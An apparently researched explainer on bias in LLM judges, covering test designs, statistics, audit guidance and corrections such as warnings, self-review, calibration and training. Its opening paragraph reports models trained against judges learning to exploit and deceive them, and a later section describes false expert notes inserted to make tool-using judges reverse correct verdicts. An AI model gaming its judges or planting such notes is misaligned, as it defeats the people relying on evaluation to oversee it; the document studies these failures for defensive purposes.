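Research that Wang cites suggests that better judges reduce the problem without removing it. Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks without checkable answers and found that the models easily exploited judges that didn't reason. Models trained with judges that did reason scored well with a separate, trusted judge, but partly by writing answers that deceived that judge too. Huang and colleagues (2026) found that models can still exploit more accurate checkers of mathematical answers, especially checkers given extra training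 for the task. The link between a judge's AUC and its resistance may therefore hold only for ordinary chatbot models used as judges, the only kind that Wang tested.

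## How to test a judge and how well corrections work

To measure how much a judge relies on form, a developer can vary correctness and presentation independently. The test needs four answers to each question: a correct one and a wrong one, each in a plain and a polished version.

### A test with four kinds of answer

1. Collect a few hundred questions with known answers.
2. Find a correct answer and a believable wrong answer to each, preferably a mistake that a model really made.
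3. Write a plain and a polished version of both. The polished versions should use the same layout and tone, and add no new claims.
4. Show the judge one answer at a time, in random order, and ask whether it is correct. Include a reference answer only if the judge will have one in practice.
5. Calculate the share of answers that the judge accepts in each of the four groups.

If the question is when the Titanic sank, the plain answers could be "1912" and "1921". The polished answers would each give one of those years in bold, in a confident sentence under a heading.

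The acceptance rates below are invented.

| | Plain | Polished | Effect of polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 90% | 96% | +6 points |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20% | 44% | +24 points |

Polish makes this judge accept 24 more of every 100 wrong answers. Comparing plain correct answers with polished wrong ones tests how well the judge tracks correctness when form works against it. The judge accepts 90% of the plain correct answers and 44% of the polished wrong ones, a margin of 46 points. When form favors the correct answer, it accepts 96% of the polished correct answers and 20% of the plain wrong ones, a margin of 76 points. A judge unaffected by form would have the same margin in both comparisons, and one that responded only to form would have a negative margin in the first. This judge therefore responds to both form and correctness.

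If half of the answers are correct, about 82% of the plain answers the judge accepts will be correct (90 out of 110), but only 69% of the polished ones (96 out of 140). Most of this drop comes from leniency. The signal detection formulas that Cai and colleagues used give a $d'$ of 2.1 for plain answers and 1.9 for polished ones, so the judge separates right from wrong almost as well in both forms. But its $c$ falls from −0.22 to −0.80, which means it accepts polished answers much more readily.

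The test covers only final answers. To test whether the judge checks reasoning, a developer would have to add correct answers reached through a false step, such as reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6s.

### Checks that make the result trustworthy

People should confirm that each polished answer makes the same claims as its plain version. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, a model added attractive formatting to the worse of two replies to "I want to argue with you" and turned it into a useful guide to debating. The edited reply was better than the other one, so the researchers' automatic filter removed the pair. Two people then checked 100 of the edited pairs that passed the filter and found that the originally better answer was still better in 97.

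The writer of a test set may accidentally leave clues to which answers are correct. Polish can't predict correctness here, because half of the polished answers are correct, but the wrong answers might be longer or contain more round numbers. A simple model trained only on such surface features can reveal these clues. If it can pick out the correct answers to new questions, the test set needs more work.

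The confidence interval should use the fact that the judge saw the same answers in both forms. Suppose there are $n = 200$ wrong answers. The judge accepts $b = 54$ of them only when they are polished and $c = 6$ only when they are plain. The effect of polish and its 95% interval are:

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = 24 \pm 7 \text{ points}$$

Treating the two versions as unrelated samples would give a wider interval, of about 9 points either way.

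Counting verdict changes in both directions matters because a one-way count can make a judge look more biased than the net change does. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* measures bias as the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after an edit. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet this was 10.2%, or 384 verdicts, but another 291 changed from wrong to correct, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 1,087 correct verdicts and gained 118, and its accuracy fell from 69.1% to about 48%.

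The questions should come from the judge's intended use, since a judge that can check school mathematics may have to guess about tax law.

### Google's audit guidance

In October 2026, Google published advice on auditing LLM judges. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, it has three parts:

- **Stability.** Run the judge several times on the same output and measure how much its scores vary.
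- **Agreement with experts.** Compare its verdicts with those of human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance.
- **Several judges.** Give each criterion, such as accuracy or tone, to a separate judge, and run at least two different models on the same output.

The guidance mentions that judges may reward long or well-formatted answers, but Lagonsin's account of it doesn't include a test that varies correctness and form separately. A judge could pass the first check by accepting the same well-written but wrong answers every time.

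The second check protects against judges that approve everything, but its result depends on which answers are in the sample. When half of the answers are correct, Cohen's kappa equals the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong ones accepted. The invented judge would therefore have a kappa of 0.76 if all the correct answers were polished and all the wrong ones plain, and 0.46 if the correct answers were plain and the wrong ones polished. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, a separate Google guide, recommends aiming for at least 0.61, which the judge would reach only on the first sample.

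Using a separate judge for each criterion can help, since GPT-4 ranked accurate answers higher in Wu and Aji's study when it judged accuracy alone. Using two models as judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each judge accepts 44% of polished wrong answers, and the developer accepts an answer only if both do. Then 19% of the wrong answers will get through if the judges' mistakes are independent, compared with 44% if they always make the same mistakes.

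Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, warns that models can agree because of a shared bias or a memorized rule of thumb, and that one model can give consistent answers for the same reasons. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. This makes a panel more diverse, but the panel will still favor polished answers if every judge on it does.

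### Swapping, rubrics and step-by-step instructions

Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge on five models from 2025 or earlier. One was an ordinary prompt. The others included:

- swapping the order of the two answers and declaring a tie if the verdict changes
- taking a majority vote over three runs
- scoring five criteria before the verdict
- reasoning step by step before the verdict
- combining the criteria, the step-by-step reasoning and the swap

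The table shows results on two benchmarks. For 400 pairs from MT-bench, it gives the percentage of human votes that the judge matched, including ties. For about 200 pairs from LLMBar, it gives the percentage of the judge's choices that were correct.

| Judge | MT-bench: ordinary | Step by step | Combined | LLMBar: ordinary | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
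| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |

The combined method performed best on MT-bench for three judges, but it made Llama 13 points less accurate on LLMBar. Testing against human votes alone would not have revealed this loss.

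The swap explains much of this. When a judge picks a different answer after the swap, the method records a tie, which can match a human vote on MT-bench but always counts as an error on LLMBar. Swapping alone lowered GPT-4o's LLMBar score from 73.4% to 62.3%. These ties are still useful if the developer sends them to a person, because they identify verdicts that depend on answer order. But swapping can't correct a judge that prefers the polished answer in both positions.

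Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's LLMBar score by 13 points and made little or no difference to the Gemini models' scores. It also reduced Claude's preference for markdown over plain prose from 0.68 to 0.49, on a scale where 0 is no preference. With the combined method, Claude's agreement with the MT-bench voters rose by 11.5 points, but its preference for markdown also rose, to 0.73. A judge can therefore agree more with people without becoming less sensitive to layout.

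Preferring markdown could be reasonable if markdown made the answers easier to read. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The sample is small, but the gap between the judges and the people is large for most of the judges. Soumik recommends putting all answers into the same format before judging, which removes differences in layout but not in tone, confidence or citations.

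### Warnings and self-review

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested two other additions to the prompt. A warning describes a specific bias before the judge decides. In self-review, the judge decides first, then checks its verdict for that bias and decides again. The researchers made three sets of 500 pairs in which the wrong answer had invented citations, confident wording or professional formatting and the correct answer was plain or hedged. They also used an existing set of mathematics pairs to test for a preference for length. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each judge chose the correct answer.

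| Judge | Invented citations: ordinary | Warning | Self-review | Length: ordinary | Warning | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 | 94.0 | 95.2 | 98.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 95.0 | 94.4 | 95.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 | 76.4 | 75.4 | 91.6 |

Lack of knowledge probably explains few of Claude's mistakes on invented citations. The questions came from TruthfulQA, and Claude was right 99% of the time in the test of confident wording, which also used TruthfulQA questions.

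The warning corrected 62 of Claude's 106 errors involving invented citations, and self-review corrected 28. In the typical failure, Claude's review identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still judged the original verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

For length bias, self-review worked better than a warning. When Claude reviewed its verdict for "any systematic bias" without being told which, accuracy rose only from 94.0% to 94.8%, so a second look alone doesn't explain the advantage. A developer who doesn't know which bias to expect can list several. When Yin and colleagues gave Claude descriptions of all seven biases in their study, it reached 97.8% on length and 84.4% on citations.

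Both methods made judges choose more correct answers in these tests, which is better evidence that they work than steadier verdicts would be. But in the three new sets, the embellished answer was always the wrong one. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would score 100% on the citation test but do badly in practice, where many citations are real. The researchers tested only two of the four groups in the test above, plain correct answers and polished wrong ones. To show that a warning helps a judge evaluate citations instead of distrusting them all, they would also need to test correct answers with real citations and wrong answers with none.

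Yin and colleagues also tried an external critic, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to detect four kinds of bias, but it helped less reliably. On the three kinds of bias not included in its training, it lowered accuracy in five of nine cases.

### Adjusting the judge's confidence

Other corrections adjust the judge's output without changing the judge itself. The regressions in AlpacaEval and HUB-J correct for features that researchers choose in advance. CaLLM, the method in *A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026), can also find error patterns that nobody has named. It learns these from labeled comparisons, using the judge's confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ.

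Let $f(X)$ be the judge's stated probability that the first answer in comparison $X$ is better, and let $Y$ be 1 if the label prefers that answer and 0 otherwise. For a group of comparisons $g$, such as those in which the first answer is longer, the bias is the largest average error in any band of confidence $I$:

$$\text{bias}_g = \max_I \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,Y - f(X) \;\big|\; g(X)=1,\; f(X)\in I\,\big]\Big|$$

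Suppose the judge's confidence in the longer answer averages 75% in one band, but people choose that answer in only 60% of those comparisons. The bias is then at least 15 percentage points, and CaLLM would lower the judge's confidence in that band.

A correction can also improve accuracy by changing verdicts. If it lowers the probability that the first answer is better from 55% to 30%, the verdict changes to the second answer. If the new probability is right, the new verdict will be correct 70% of the time and the old one 30%, a gain of 40 points. If 10% of verdicts change this way, overall accuracy rises by 4 points.

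With the open model Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge, CaLLM reduced the median error by about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for answers from the judge's own model family. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 points across five datasets.

Most of the datasets record which answer people preferred, so these gains mostly reflect how well CaLLM has learned to predict human preferences, including any preference for long answers.

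Training on known answers would avoid this problem, but the judge could learn how correct answers look in a particular benchmark. CaLLM raised accuracy on RewardBench to 93% after training on four fifths of the benchmark and testing on the rest. Surface features alone predict many of RewardBench's labels, so some of the improvement may come from this kind of learning. Testing the corrected judge on a different benchmark would show how much of the gain carries over. According to the paper, CaLLM also doesn't establish whether a feature such as length caused the judge's error, and its guarantees are weaker for rare groups.

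### Training on biased examples

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* tries to correct the judge itself by training it. The researchers kept the better answer in each pair and had GPT-4o write additional worse answers with subtle errors and a feature such as false authority or attractive formatting. They rewarded the judge for choosing the better answer.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B in percent. The biased pairs come from JudgeBiasBench, the researchers' own test, which adds a feature to the worse answer and removes it from the better one. The JudgeBench score counts a verdict only if it is correct in both answer orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

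| Training | Correct verdicts lost after biased edits | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, biased pairs | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9 | 71.8 | 61.4 | 37.1 |
| Ordinary pairs only | 20.7 | 73.1 | 64.9 | 53.4 |
| With biased examples | 10.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 | 49.7 |

Adding biased examples halved the share of correct verdicts that the judge lost. But nearly all of the improvement in detecting wrong answers on JudgeBench came from ordinary training, and the biased examples lowered that score slightly. Reward models trained with the full method scored 3 to 4 points lower on JudgeBench than those trained in the standard way, but slightly higher on RM-Bench. Increasing the share of biased examples mostly made the Qwen judge worse on general benchmarks without making it more resistant to bias.

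The trained judge was also more accurate on the biased pairs than on the original ones. A judge that had only learned to ignore citations or formatting should be about equally accurate on both. This judge may have learned to count these features against an answer, because they always marked the worse answer in the added training examples. That would raise its benchmark score, since the benchmark also puts the features in the worse answer. Testing the judge on correct answers with and without these features would expose the problem, because a judge that counts them against an answer would accept fewer of the answers that have them.

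### Whether tools solve the problem

A judge that can run code, query a database or open a web page doesn't have to rely on how an answer looks. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four such judges on about 980 records of AI agents at work, including software repairs, database tasks and web research. The judges decided whether the agent in each record had completed its task, and automatic checks supplied the correct verdicts.

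Even with these tools, the judges were right only 70.5% to 76.3% of the time. Three of them scored 78% or 79% on the software repairs, where most of the agent's attempts had succeeded, so a judge that accepted every attempt might have done nearly as well.

Brown and colleagues then added a false note to the prompt, saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and disagreed with the verdict the judge had given without the note. They ran each judge three times with the note and three times without it, and used the majority verdict from each set. In the table, the second column of figures counts only the verdicts that the note changed from right to wrong, as if it had been added only where the judge was right. The third also counts those it changed from wrong to right.

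| Judge | Accuracy without a note | Notes only against correct verdicts | Notes against all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% |

Opus was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate when the note contradicted its correct verdicts. The effect also varied by task. Sonnet reversed 3% of its correct verdicts on software repairs, while Qwen reversed 77% on database tasks, though the Qwen figure comes from only 47 cases.

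The judges often found the right evidence and then decided against it. In one case, a judge confirmed that an agent had copied all 200 customer records into a database, then failed the work because the supposed expert had failed it. A panel of three models classified 67% to 75% of the Claude judges' harmful reversals as this kind of deference. The open models more often invented a fault or stopped checking too early.

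The Claude judges also reversed more verdicts in runs where they investigated for longer. Harder tasks may lead to both longer investigation and more reversals, so this doesn't show that investigation causes deference. But it also doesn't support the idea that telling a judge to investigate more will fix the problem.

These notes were claims about the work, like the invented dates and reviewer comments in earlier studies. The experiment didn't vary how the work itself was presented, so it doesn't measure how well tools protect a judge from being swayed by polished presentation. But it shows that access to decisive evidence isn't enough if the judge gives more weight to something else.

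The best of four simple defenses was one line warning Sonnet that earlier reviews might be unreliable and telling it to reach its own conclusion. It reduced harmful reversals from 18% to 5% of correct verdicts, but also reduced helpful reversals from 30% to 12% of wrong verdicts. At those rates, a judge that was right 75% of the time without notes would be right about 74% of the time when a note contradicted every verdict. The instruction protects the judge from misleading notes but doesn't help it find mistakes it would miss without them. Brown and colleagues wrote the line knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it may work less well against other misleading information.
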